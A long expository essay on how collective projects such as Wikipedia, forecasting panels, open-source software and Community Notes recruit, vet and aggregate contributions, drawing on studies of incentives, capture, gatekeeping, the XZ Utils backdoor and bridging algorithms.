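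Hong and colleagues compared two ways of paying simulated people for their predictions. Under "individual" incentives, each correct prediction earns 1. Under "market" incentives, it earns the total number of people divided by the number who were right. With 101 people, that is about 1.3 if 76 were right and about 4 if only 25 were. The simulated people also either learned alone or could copy someone who had earned more. The table shows how often the majority was right over 30,000 rounds.

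| Payment | Learning alone | Able to copy others |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every correct prediction | 87.39% | 84.83% |
| Larger reward when fewer people are right | 96.35% | 95.44% |

When people can copy each other, features that are already popular become more popular, even though they are no more informative. Market payments counteract this by rewarding people who are right when most others are wrong, as those who watch a neglected feature often are. In a version with nine features of varying importance, the conditions that produced the most accurate groups also produced the least accurate individuals. The gain was small when one feature was much more informative than the rest. In that case, market payments and learning alone got the group to 88.16 per cent accuracy, barely above the 87.5 per cent that anyone could reach by watching that feature.

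In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) asked 141 people, in 23 groups, to use their phones to mark places on a map of London, answering questions such as where most of the city's Korean residents live. After a first answer, participants saw the map again, sometimes with a star at the group's average position, and then gave a final answer. One scheme gave them entries in a prize draw when their own answers were accurate, and the other when the group's average was accurate.

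When people were paid for their own accuracy, seeing the star drew their answers together and moved the group's average further from the truth. The researchers put the probability of each effect above 99 per cent. When people were paid for the group's accuracy, there was little evidence that the star changed the spread of answers or the group's error. This is encouraging, but finding strong evidence of an effect under only one scheme is not in itself strong evidence that the schemes differ. The researchers also found no strong evidence that the payment scheme affected group error on average across both star conditions.

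Bazazi and colleagues present their result as a challenge to models in which individual rewards produce useful diversity. I think the conflict with the Michigan model is mostly about terminology. In their London experiment, the individual reward didn't depend on how many others were right, so it resembles what the model calls individual incentives. The model also predicts that groups do worst when this kind of pay is combined with copying. The experiment didn't test market incentives, which pay people more for being right when others are wrong, and the model doesn't cover paying people for the group's result.

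Some other experiments had different results. Andersson and colleagues, cited in *The power of social influence*, a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, found that individual incentives reduced the effect of conformity on predictions of stock prices. An organiser who collects estimates can hide them from the other participants, but Wikipedia's editors have to see each other's work to improve it. So it matters more on Wikipedia whether editors care about the article or about their own standing.

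### A common cause can be the wrong one

Everything so far might suggest that a group with a strong common purpose will do well. Croatian Wikipedia is the hardest case for that view. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled it and used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation, including articles that played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War. The group was cohesive, its members worked hard and they seem to have agreed about what they were building. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, put the problem into the title of its 2021 assessment, *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia: Encyclopaedia of Knowledge or Encyclopaedia for the Nation?*

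This is capture, in which a group controls a process's rules or offices and uses them for its own ends. Administrators can block accounts, and blocked editors can't take part in decisions, including the choice of new administrators. Suppose an edition has twenty regular editors, eight who support the administrators and twelve who oppose them. If the administrators find reasons to block five opponents, their supporters win the next vote by eight to seven, even if every vote is counted correctly. An outsider who looked only at that vote would see a community governing itself by majority, and would notice the problem only by asking who was missing.

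In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill try to explain why the Croatian edition was captured while the Serbian edition, which was of roughly similar size and age and faced similar threats, largely escaped. They interviewed people from both editions and others who work across Wikimedia. They propose that three features together left the Croatian edition open to capture: people saw it as a valuable target, its early administrators admitted few others to their ranks, and the community preferred to run things through personal relationships instead of formal procedures.

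Two editions can't establish a general law, and a scandal may change how people interviewed afterward remember the early years. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame the capture on open editing alone, since anyone could edit the Serbian edition too. It also suggests that cohesion is a poor safeguard, because when decisions depend on personal loyalty, a close-knit group makes dissent harder.

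The content of the standards therefore matters as much as whether people share them. "Write what serves the nation" gives contributors a common goal and a way to decide what counts as an improvement, but only members of the group can judge whether an edit meets it. If the standard is "Write what reliable sources support", an outsider can open the source and find that it does not support the text, which can embarrass the people who enforce the standard. Such checks are not enough if nobody can act on the results. Croatia's education minister was warning students away from the site in 2013, yet the administrators stayed in control for years afterwards. Blocked users needed to be able to appeal to someone the administrators could not block, and the administrators began to lose control only when volunteers from the wider Wikimedia community became involved and voted to ban one of the leading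 administrators from all Wikimedia projects.

### Larry Sanger and the rule against recruiting supporters

The English Wikipedia is not in a comparable state, but people on several sides accuse it of something similar. In June 2026, administrators banned Larry Sanger, its co-founder. He had tried to start a project on "intellectual diversity" and to recruit his followers to help change the rules on how articles represent viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. According to Gustafson, he was banned for canvassing outside Wikipedia and for not being there to build an encyclopaedia, and the draft project was not an offence in itself.

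Gustafson, who defends the ban, argues that editors who selectively invite their own allies are trying to rig a discussion. They also make oversight harder, because other editors can inspect everything that happens on Wikipedia but not what someone writes to followers elsewhere. This seems right, if incomplete. If Sanger's followers had arrived in large numbers, their agreement would have reflected who his audience was more than the merits of his proposals.

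Sanger complained that the existing participants were already one-sided, and a rule against bringing in new ones doesn't correct that. Fernandez makes the same point for different reasons, writing about Wikipedia's consensus in general rather than about Sanger. He objects that editors dismiss newcomers who arrive for a discussion as "meat puppets", and even discount established editors who heard about it through a social media post. This leaves decisions about the world's largest reference work to a handful of people who, he says, are almost certainly English-speaking white men with free time.

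Both arguments can be correct. Existing participants may be unrepresentative, and one man's followers may be unrepresentative in a different way, so combining them produces a balanced group only by luck. Someone who wanted more diversity could invite people widely, without selecting them for their likely vote. A community that bans selective invitations but makes no effort to invite people widely should expect some doubt that its rule is only about fairness.

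### What a ban leaves in place

The ADL objects to Wikipedia's content as well as its editors' conduct. In March 2025 it said that 30 editors appeared to be coordinating to slant articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and that they communicated with each other up to 18 times more than comparable groups of editors. *Damage Done*, the ADL's October 2026 follow-up, claims that much of the biased editing is still in place.

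Three days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses out of the main article on Hamas and into a separate one called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was drawing up to a million views a day at the time, and ynet reports that the new one drew only thousands. The move exposes a weakness in the rules described above, because each sentence could still be accurate and well sourced while far fewer people read it. Editors can check a citation in minutes, but they need much longer to argue about whether material belongs in the main article, which is a question of due weight.

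The statistics are harder to interpret. The ADL found that 346 of 382 edits (91 per cent) made by one banned editor, Iskandar323, on six articles had survived. As ynet points out, this does not mean that the surviving edits are wrong. Without the survival rate for an ordinary experienced editor's edits, it is also unclear whether 91 per cent is high, low or typical. On articles about sexual violence during the attack, 19 accounts that the ADL considers biased made 832 of 9,576 revisions, or under 9 per cent. A small share can still matter if it includes repeated reversals of the same key phrase, and the ADL counted at least 89 reversals by these accounts.

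The ADL also reports that visible coordination fell sharply after its first investigation. Joint conversations on discussion pages fell by about 95 per cent, and editing close together on the same articles fell by about 88 per cent. Total edits fell by only 27 per cent while the group shrank by about a third, so the remaining members each edited slightly more on average. The ADL thinks coordination probably moved somewhere less visible. In a summary carried by Israel National News, it describes the newer techniques as "more subtle and defensible under Wikipedia's rules". But people who had stopped coordinating and kept editing would leave the same public record. The ADL concedes, as Stub notes, that overlapping edits do not establish coordination.

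In March 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation replied that the first report contained "unsupported and problematic claims", that the ADL had never asked the Foundation for context, and that the ADL had misrepresented rules and enforcement that already dealt with the problem. Duffy reports that eight editors had been barred from the topic that January, and that the Arbitration Committee, a group of volunteers whom other editors elect to deal with conduct, had restricted articles on the conflict to experienced editors. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says* reports that the committee went on to ban Iskandar323 by seven votes to five in January 2026 and M.Bitton by twelve to none that April.

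*Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (November 2026), by the advocacy group Tech for Palestine, reverses the accusation, describing the ADL as running a pressure campaign against the Foundation and as one of several organisations that gather information on editors to expose and intimidate them. If editors fear exposure, some will leave contested subjects, and those who remain may not be the most neutral. The ADL and Tech for Palestine are both parties to the dispute, so neither's description of the other should carry much weight without independent evidence.

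The ADL's main request is for a structured audit of articles that banned editors substantially rewrote. One can support an audit without accepting the ADL's view of a neutral article. The committee banned Iskandar323 for repeatedly breaking an earlier topic ban, which doesn't show whether his edits were accurate. Editors could check random samples of edits by him, by editors on the other side and by uninvolved editors against the cited sources. If his edits failed no more often than the others, the 91 per cent would no longer look alarming. If they failed much more often, there would be a strong case for reviewing the rest. The main difficulty would be finding auditors whom both sides trust.

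### Articles written by AI

In March 2026, the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against articles written by AI. The main argument for it is the time needed to check such articles. A language model can produce a fluent article in seconds with citations that do not support the sentences they follow, and a volunteer may need hours to discover this. The rule on sources works only if checking a claim does not take much more work than making it, which is no longer the case when a model writes the article, even if most of the sentences are true.

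However, the existing rules already forbid unsupported claims, regardless of who or what wrote them. A careful person could break the guideline with an accurate article by verifying every line of a model's draft, and the guideline doesn't cover nonsense that someone invents by hand. It is also hard to enforce, because editors often have to guess from the style of a text whether a model wrote it, and they will sometimes accuse people who write stiffly.

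I find the guideline reasonable for now, mainly because volunteers' time is scarce and a rule about how people write can save a lot of it. But it is a less direct standard than the rule on sources, because an outsider can check whether a book supports a sentence but usually has no comparable way to find out who wrote the sentence.

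## Deciding who may contribute and who has the last word

The organiser has to decide whether to apply a standard before or after a contribution is published. Wikipedia and scientific journals both require evidence for claims, but Wikipedia's editors usually remove an unsupported sentence after it has appeared, while a journal's editor would refuse to print it. Wikipedia's readers may therefore see a false claim until someone removes it, whereas a journal's editor may wrongly reject a true claim that readers then never see.

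### Four places for oversight

An organiser can check people before they join, check each contribution before it appears, correct contributions afterwards, or make the final decision once the crowd has finished.

| Where oversight sits | What it prevents | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at entry, such as an account or a qualification | Casual vandalism, spam, unskilled work | Good contributors who don't qualify or don't bother | Barely, because people who stay away leave no record |
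| Review before acceptance | Errors reaching the public | Reviewers' time, and delay | A long queue and little finished work |
| Correction afterwards | Lasting damage | Harm done before anyone notices, and correctors' time | Errors that stay up for months |
| Reserved final decision | Results that are unlawful or unworkable | Participants' trust, if the decision looks arbitrary | Decisions that often overrule the crowd without good reasons |

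The reviewers need not be experts. On Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, other users rate each note before it appears to everyone. An organisation that keeps the final decision can still invite public input. OpenAI, for instance, has asked the public how its models should behave and then reviewed the answers internally.

Many projects combine several kinds of oversight. *Textual Curation*, a book about Wikipedia and an eighteenth-century encyclopaedia, describes how Wikipedia lets anyone edit most pages but heavily restricts editing of its front page. Wikipedia also restricts editing of the article featured there, some policy pages, and some articles on subjects that are contentious or in the news.

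Vandalism is much easier to notice than the loss of potential contributors, because people complain about a vandalised page but not when they see a sign-up form and close the tab. An organiser who mostly responds to complaints will therefore keep adding barriers to contributing, whether or not they are worth having.

### Nupedia's seven stages

Wikipedia began as a side project of Nupedia, an encyclopaedia with strict review that Jimmy Wales launched in 2000 with Larry Sanger as editor-in-chief. Nupedia's editors wanted expert authors, and each article had to pass through seven stages: assignment, finding a lead reviewer, lead review, open review, lead copy-editing, open copy-editing and final approval. Nupedia approved about 20 articles in its first year and had about 25 when it closed in 2003. Wikipedia, which opened in January 2001 partly to supply Nupedia with drafts, had nearly 20,000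 articles a year later.

Seven stages can stop most articles even if no reviewer ever rejects one. If an article has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each stage, because volunteers are sometimes busy or lose interest, only 21 per cent of articles (0.8⁷) will get through all seven.

The counts exaggerate the difference, since many of Wikipedia's early articles were only a few sentences long. But other people could extend those articles, and open entry let them discover that they liked doing it. *Textual Curation* cites a 2007 study in which about 4,200 people, or 0.1 per cent of editors, had contributed nearly half of Wikipedia's content. An entrance test probably would not have identified them in advance.

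Ephraim Chambers, who published his *Cyclopædia* in 1728, invited contributions from craftsmen and the public, and suggested that the talk at some coffee-house tables rivalled that of foreign academies. But printed encyclopaedias had a better reason than Wikipedia to review contributions before publishing them. A new edition appeared about once a decade, so a printed error stayed there for years, while Wikipedia's editors can fix an error in minutes if they notice it.

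### Wikipedia against Britannica

Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in *Nature* in December 2005, reported the best-known test of the quality of Wikipedia's articles. *Nature* sent each specialist a pair of entries on the same scientific subject, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica's website, without saying which was which. In 42 usable reviews, the specialists found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia.

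Britannica replied in March 2006 with *Fatally Flawed*. It complained that some of the texts *Nature* had sent to reviewers came from a yearbook or an edition for students rather than the encyclopaedia itself. *Nature* had also shortened some entries, and one reviewer criticised an article on lipids for omissions after seeing only its introduction. Britannica said that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' claims, some of which were wrong or matters of opinion, and had refused to release their full reports. It added that even by *Nature*'s figures, Wikipedia had about a third more errors, so the two were not equally accurate.

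*Nature* refused to retract the article and answered that the specialists didn't know which encyclopaedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both alike. This is a good reply to the complaint about careless reviewers, but not to the one about shortened texts. Cutting most of a long article creates omissions, and if *Nature* cut Britannica's articles more than Wikipedia's, the real gap was wider than the published one.

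Wikipedia was probably less accurate than Britannica on these subjects, though much closer than one would expect of a site that checked articles after publishing them. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from reviewing articles before publication, because Britannica also had paid editors and invited authors. The comparison also covered only science, where editors can often settle a dispute by looking something up.

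### How Wikipedia treated its newcomers

Correcting contributions afterwards keeps entry open, but it can still drive people away. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, investigated whether Wikipedia's quality control was partly responsible. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and people who could not see the dates judged the newcomers' first edits. Newcomers counted as "desirable" if they seemed to be trying to help, even if they did it badly.

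The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2 per cent in early 2005 to 79.8 per cent in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, however, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit from their first session reverted (completely undone by another editor) rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the share who were still editing two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent.

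Software had made it quick to reject an edit without explaining why. By custom, a Wikipedia editor who undoes a change should respond if its author objects on the discussion page. In 2010, editors who had reverted a newcomer by hand responded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who used Huggle, a program designed for judging edits as fast as possible. Halfaker and colleagues also counted 918 newcomers who had tried to discuss a revert with a bot, but none of the major bots could reply.

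Changing the rules had also become harder for newcomers. Wikipedia accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011 people proposed only 16.

Halfaker and colleagues conclude that these changes caused the decline "at least in part". In their statistical model, newcomers were less likely to stay if someone had rejected their first edits, but also if they had simply arrived later. By a rough calculation, even if first-session reverts drove nobody away in 2006 and everyone they affected in 2007, the share who stayed would have fallen only from 25.6 per cent to 20.9 per cent (0.818 × 25.6). It actually fell to 11.7 per cent, so these reverts explain at most about a third of the drop.

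Deleted articles, automated warnings and later reverts may explain some of the rest. The easy work may also have run out. Halfaker and colleagues doubt this because only 0.362 per cent of articles were rated "good". But improving a mediocre article is harder than starting a missing one and may appeal to fewer people.

### Making people create accounts

Requiring an account seems a much lower barrier than Nupedia's. Registering takes little time, and one might expect the requirement to deter mainly vandals, since by some measures unregistered editors commit as much as 97 per cent of the vandalism on Wikipedia. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that introduced this requirement, all belonging to Wikia, a company whose volunteers write about subjects such as video games and television series. They compared activity in the eight weeks before and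 after each change, allowing for each wiki's existing trend.

On a typical wiki, reverted edits fell from about 44 a week to 10, and edits that nobody reverted fell from 617 to 409. The requirement therefore kept out 34 bad edits a week, along with 208 that were good enough to keep. A stricter measure of quality, based on words that survive later revisions, fell by 44 per cent.

These results are compatible with the figure of 97 per cent, which means that nearly all vandals are unregistered, not that nearly all unregistered editors are vandals.

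People who already had accounts also contributed less, even though the new rule required little of them beyond logging in. Hill and Shaw's estimates imply that their unreverted edits fell by about 37 per cent, although having less vandalism to clean up might have freed them to contribute more. Hill and Shaw think that unregistered visitors' edits, including poor ones, prompt regular contributors to work on a page.

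One reason for caution is that the wikis' administrators generally wanted the requirement, so their communities may differ from others. Hill and Shaw do not claim that the results apply elsewhere. Unreverted edits also fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50, and such an edit could be anything from a single comma to a whole new section. Eight weeks is too short to show whether a community that requires accounts gradually becomes friendlier or better organised.

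### Selecting people by their record

Having an account doesn't show that someone is competent. When questions have definite answers, an organiser can select people by their past accuracy instead, but this is difficult because a good record may not last. In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that his forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

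Mannes and colleagues suggest ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top few, so that the organiser doesn't need to know who is best. They tested this on 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and about 28,000 economic forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives the error of each method as a fraction of the average individual's error. The figures for the top few are averages over groups of two to ten.

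| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Follow the best person in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow the best person over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average the top few from the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average the top few over the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Relying on the single top-ranked person was the worst policy both in the laboratory and in economic forecasting. Averaging the top few did about as well as averaging everyone, and clearly better only for economic forecasters ranked on the last round. Ranking people on a longer record helped in the laboratory but not in economics, perhaps because people who understand the economy in one decade do not always understand it in the next. In the published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes and colleagues analyse 90 data sets and conclude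 that five judges work well in a wide range of settings. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that the ten economists with the best results over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and that adding more people then made the forecast worse.

According to Tisdall's (2024) lecture slides, *Evidence-based Decision Making*, the full crowd does best when people differ little in skill and when two people's estimates often fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is called bracketing. Soll (2013), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, adds that anyone who follows a single expert must be able to identify one of the better judges.

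A made-up example shows how these conditions interact. Fifty people estimate a quantity, and none has a systematic bias. Five are skilled, with a typical error of 5, and the other 45 have a typical error of 20. The organiser averages either everyone's estimates or those of five chosen people.

| Whose estimates the organiser averages | Typical error, independent | Typical error, correlation 0.2 |
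|---|---|---|
| All fifty people | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| The five skilled people | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Three skilled people and two others | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Five people who are not skilled | 8.9 | 12.0 |

If errors are independent, selecting five people perfectly barely helps, and choosing two of the five wrongly more than doubles the error. If errors have a correlation of 0.2, the full crowd gains less from its size, and even a selection with two mistakes is more accurate than the full crowd. An organiser who suspects correlated errors therefore has more reason to select, and the selection need not be perfect. But choosing five people by reputation alone could still be much worse than asking everyone.

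Selectors also tend to choose too few people. Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students to pick among eleven economists' forecasts of an interest rate over 24 rounds. Only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all eleven forecasts every time. Students who could choose any number of economists most often chose two. Always using the previous round's top two would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all eleven and 0.46 for the top six.

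The Good Judgment Project had better information for choosing people. From 2011 to 2015, it competed in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a leader would still be in office on a certain date. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2 per cent into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that this sorting improved accuracy, as did training in probability and working in teams.

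Philip Tetlock led the project with Mellers. *Superforecasting* (2015), his book with Dan Gardner, reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their standing from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have. The contrast with Sohn is probably due in part to the many questions each volunteer had answered before the project chose anyone. But the superforecasters also had unusually able teammates, so their later success wasn't all due to selection.

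Without a record like that, there may be few people worth selecting. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, the typical forecaster did no better than chance on 54 questions, and only six individuals beat the plain average of everyone's forecasts. An organiser choosing someone on the first day would probably not have picked one of those six.

### XZ Utils and a trusted contributor

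XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the software engineer Russ Cox, reconstructs what followed. In 2022, several accounts that may have belonged to the same operation complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was soon publishing releases.

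In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ containing a backdoor, hidden code that would have let whoever held the right key run commands remotely on many Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

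Collin had done roughly what a careful curator should do, admitting someone only after a long period of good work. A forecaster's record is useful because skill on past questions usually carries over to new ones. But good work is weak evidence of a contributor's intentions, because someone who plans to do harm after gaining trust will behave until then like someone who doesn't.

How much one person can do alone also matters. If one of five selected forecasters dishonestly raises a forecast by 100, the group's average rises by 20. Jia Tan could publish a release without anyone else's approval. Part of the attack was in the package that users downloaded but not in the public source code that other programmers were likely to read. A second person could have noticed the difference by rebuilding the package from that source and comparing the two. This check would have made the attack harder but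 not impossible, because Jia Tan had disguised the rest as ordinary test files. XZ had also hardly had a second person to do the check before Jia Tan arrived.

Openness alone did not prevent the attack either. Anyone could have examined the release, but nobody found the backdoor for about a month, until one person became curious about a half-second delay and discovered it.

### When a gate is worth having

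A gate is worth having if the damage it prevents exceeds the value of the contributions it loses. Write B for the number of bad contributions it would keep out, and D for the average damage each would do before someone corrected it, including the corrector's time. Write G for the number of good contributions it would lose, and V for their average value. Leaving aside the cost of running the gate, it is worth having if

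B × D > G × V.

Hill and Shaw's typical wiki lost 34 bad edits and 208 good ones, so the loss was worthwhile only if a bad edit did more than six times as much harm as a good edit did good. (Hill and Shaw say seven because they divide all 242 lost edits, including the bad ones, by 34.) A bad edit seems unlikely to do that much harm on a wiki about a television series, where anyone can undo it with a click or two.

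The damage a bad contribution does depends on how long it lasts, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can reverse its effects. Halfaker and colleagues describe a Wikipedia bot, ClueBot NG, that rejected over 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Vandalism removed that quickly hardly justifies restricting who may edit. Believable lies last longer. In 2005, a hoax linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for about four months. Wikipedia then stopped unregistered visitors from creating articles and adopted stricter rules for articles about living people, but it still let anyone edit most existing pages. This response was sensible because it put the restrictions near where bad edits did the most harm.

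One bad release of XZ could have done enormous damage, and reverting a file would not have repaired computers that attackers had already broken into. That risk justifies checking every release, even one from a trusted maintainer. Strangers can still be allowed to suggest improvements, because a suggestion does no harm until someone accepts it.

Organisers can easily underestimate V, because a newcomer's first contribution is often trivial. Suppose one newcomer in ten stays and makes 100 more edits of the same value. Turning a newcomer away then loses the project 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 edits on average, instead of one.

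G is the hardest number to find because nobody sees the contributions that a gate prevents. An organiser who reviews contributions before acceptance can accept a random sample of the safe ones that reviewers would have rejected, and see how many prove useful. One who requires accounts can exempt a random half of visitors for two months and compare what the two groups contribute.

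## Combining contributions into one result

The aggregation rule determines how much each contribution counts, so one person can decide the result even when everyone is invited to contribute. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity and all mean to answer about 100, but one leaves out the decimal point in 100.00 and enters 10,000. The mean rises from about 100 to about 199. The median hardly moves because it depends only on how many entries lie on each side of it, so a very high entry counts the same as a slightly high one.

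The median is the safer choice for an open form on a website, where some entries may be wildly wrong. When nobody makes wild errors, though, the median wastes information. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of about 157 estimates is as accurate as the mean of 100. At Plymouth, for instance, the mean was exactly right and the median was 11 lb too high. A common compromise is to discard the highest and lowest tenth of the entries and average the rest.

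The median can also fail to reflect a minority's view. Suppose 60 people think a bridge needs no repairs, and 40 people, including every engineer who has inspected it, think the repairs will cost £5 million. The median is zero and the mean is £2 million. If the engineers are right, both figures are far too low, and only a rule that gives the engineers extra weight will get close.

### Weighting people by how often they are right

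When a question has two possible answers, the extra weight can be calculated exactly. If someone is right with probability p, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by p/(1 − p). A person who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If voters err independently and the odds were even to begin with, one 90 per cent voter should prevail over five 60 per cent voters, who together multiply the odds by only 7.6 (1.5⁵), but not over six, who multiply them by 11.4 (1.5⁶). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the ideal rule is to add up the votes with a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) each, which is zero for someone who is right half the time.

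For numerical estimates, the ideal weight is one divided by the person's error variance. In the earlier example of five skilled people among fifty, averaging only the skilled five gave a typical error of 2.2 when errors were independent. Weighting all fifty people this way reduces the error to 1.8, because the less skilled people still know something.

The simplest way for the organiser to estimate the weights is to mix in questions with known answers. However, short tests give extreme results, and someone who gets ten out of ten would receive infinite weight under the formula. One remedy is to add one right answer and one wrong answer to everyone's score, which gives this person 11 out of 12 and odds of 11 to 1.

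In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining people's answers without knowing any of the correct ones. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and uses these answers to estimate each person's error rates. It then reweights everyone's votes, which changes some of the provisional answers, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing. It can also estimate separate rates for different kinds of mistake, such as a doctor's missed diagnoses and false alarms.

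It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without an answer key, but agreement between people carries the necessary information. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer many yes-or-no questions independently. Write e = 2p − 1 for each person's edge over guessing, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and someone who never errs has an edge of 1. For any two people,

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = e₁ × e₂.

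If Ana and Ben agree on 74 per cent of questions, Ana and Cleo on 58 per cent, and Ben and Cleo on 56 per cent, the products of each pair's edges are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ana's edge squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Her edge is 0.8, so she is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for Ben and 60 per cent for Cleo.

The organiser has to assume that most people do better than chance, because an edge of −0.8 has the same square as 0.8 and three people who were usually wrong could produce the same agreement rates. The assumption that people answer independently matters even more. Suppose Ben and Cleo both copy a website that is right 60 per cent of the time. They will agree with each other on every question and with Ana on 58 per cent. The calculation then gives Ben and Cleo an accuracy of 100 per cent and Ana an accuracy of 58 per cent, although she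 is still right 90 per cent of the time.

### Asking people what others will say

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a different way to find a knowledgeable minority. The organiser asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more support than people predicted.

For example, suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 per cent say yes. The capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect most others to agree, and might predict on average that 83 per cent will say yes. People who know it is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, and might predict 60 per cent. The average prediction across the whole crowd is then about 75 per cent. "Yes" got fewer votes than predicted and "no" got more, so "no" wins with 35 per cent of the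 vote.

The rule needs no record of past accuracy, so it can work on a single question. But it assumes that people who expect to be in the minority usually have better information, and conspiracy theorists also expect to be in the minority. If 10 per cent of people believe that the Moon landings were faked and everybody expects the figure to be 5 per cent, "faked" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

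### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

Reliability weights and surprising popularity both treat disagreement as error about a fact. On social media, people also disagree because a correction helps or hurts their side. Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections on X (then Twitter), began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful". A large political camp could meet that threshold without persuading anyone else.

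Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced it. It is a form of bridging, which ranks items by support from people who usually disagree instead of by total support. The model scores a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0 (later versions score "somewhat helpful" as 0.5), and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note quality + (rater outlook × note outlook).

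Leniency is how readily a person calls notes helpful in general. Each rater and each note also has an outlook, a number that can be positive or negative. When a rater's outlook and a note's outlook have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once, and people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar outlooks. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative outlooks correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

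The search penalises large values, and the penalty on note quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on outlooks, so if outlook can explain a note's support, the model attributes most of that support to outlook. A note's quality rises much only when people across the range of outlooks support it. X publishes a note if its quality reaches about 0.40, and in the 2022 version a note at −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful. Notes in between are labelled "needs more ratings".

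A simplified example has 80 raters of one outlook and 20 of the other.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 80 | 80 (100%) | 60 (75%) |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 | 4 (20%) | 15 (75%) |
| Plain vote | 84 | 75 |
| Average of the two camps' rates | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Note A wins a plain vote and would just have met the old 84 per cent threshold. With the larger camp's outlook set to +1 and the smaller one's to −1, note A's ratings fit a base of 0.60 and a note outlook of 0.40, since 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 for the larger camp and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for the smaller. Note B's ratings fit a higher base, 0.75, and a note outlook of zero, so B wins under bridging.

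The base includes the global average and the raters' leniency, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.40 threshold. If those two added up to 0.25, A's quality would be 0.35 and B's 0.50, and X would publish only B. The real penalties would make these numbers smaller, and real outlooks vary continuously. Averaging the two camps gives each of the 20 raters as much influence as four of the 80. This corrects for one camp's larger numbers, whether or not that camp is right.

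The 2022 system also weighted people by reliability in a crude way. It ran the model once, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time, dropped authors whose notes had done badly, and ran the model again. This removed about half of all raters and ratings. As in Dawid and Skene's method, raters were judged against results derived from the crowd's own ratings, so a rater who was often right when the consensus was wrong would have been dropped.

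### Whether the notes work

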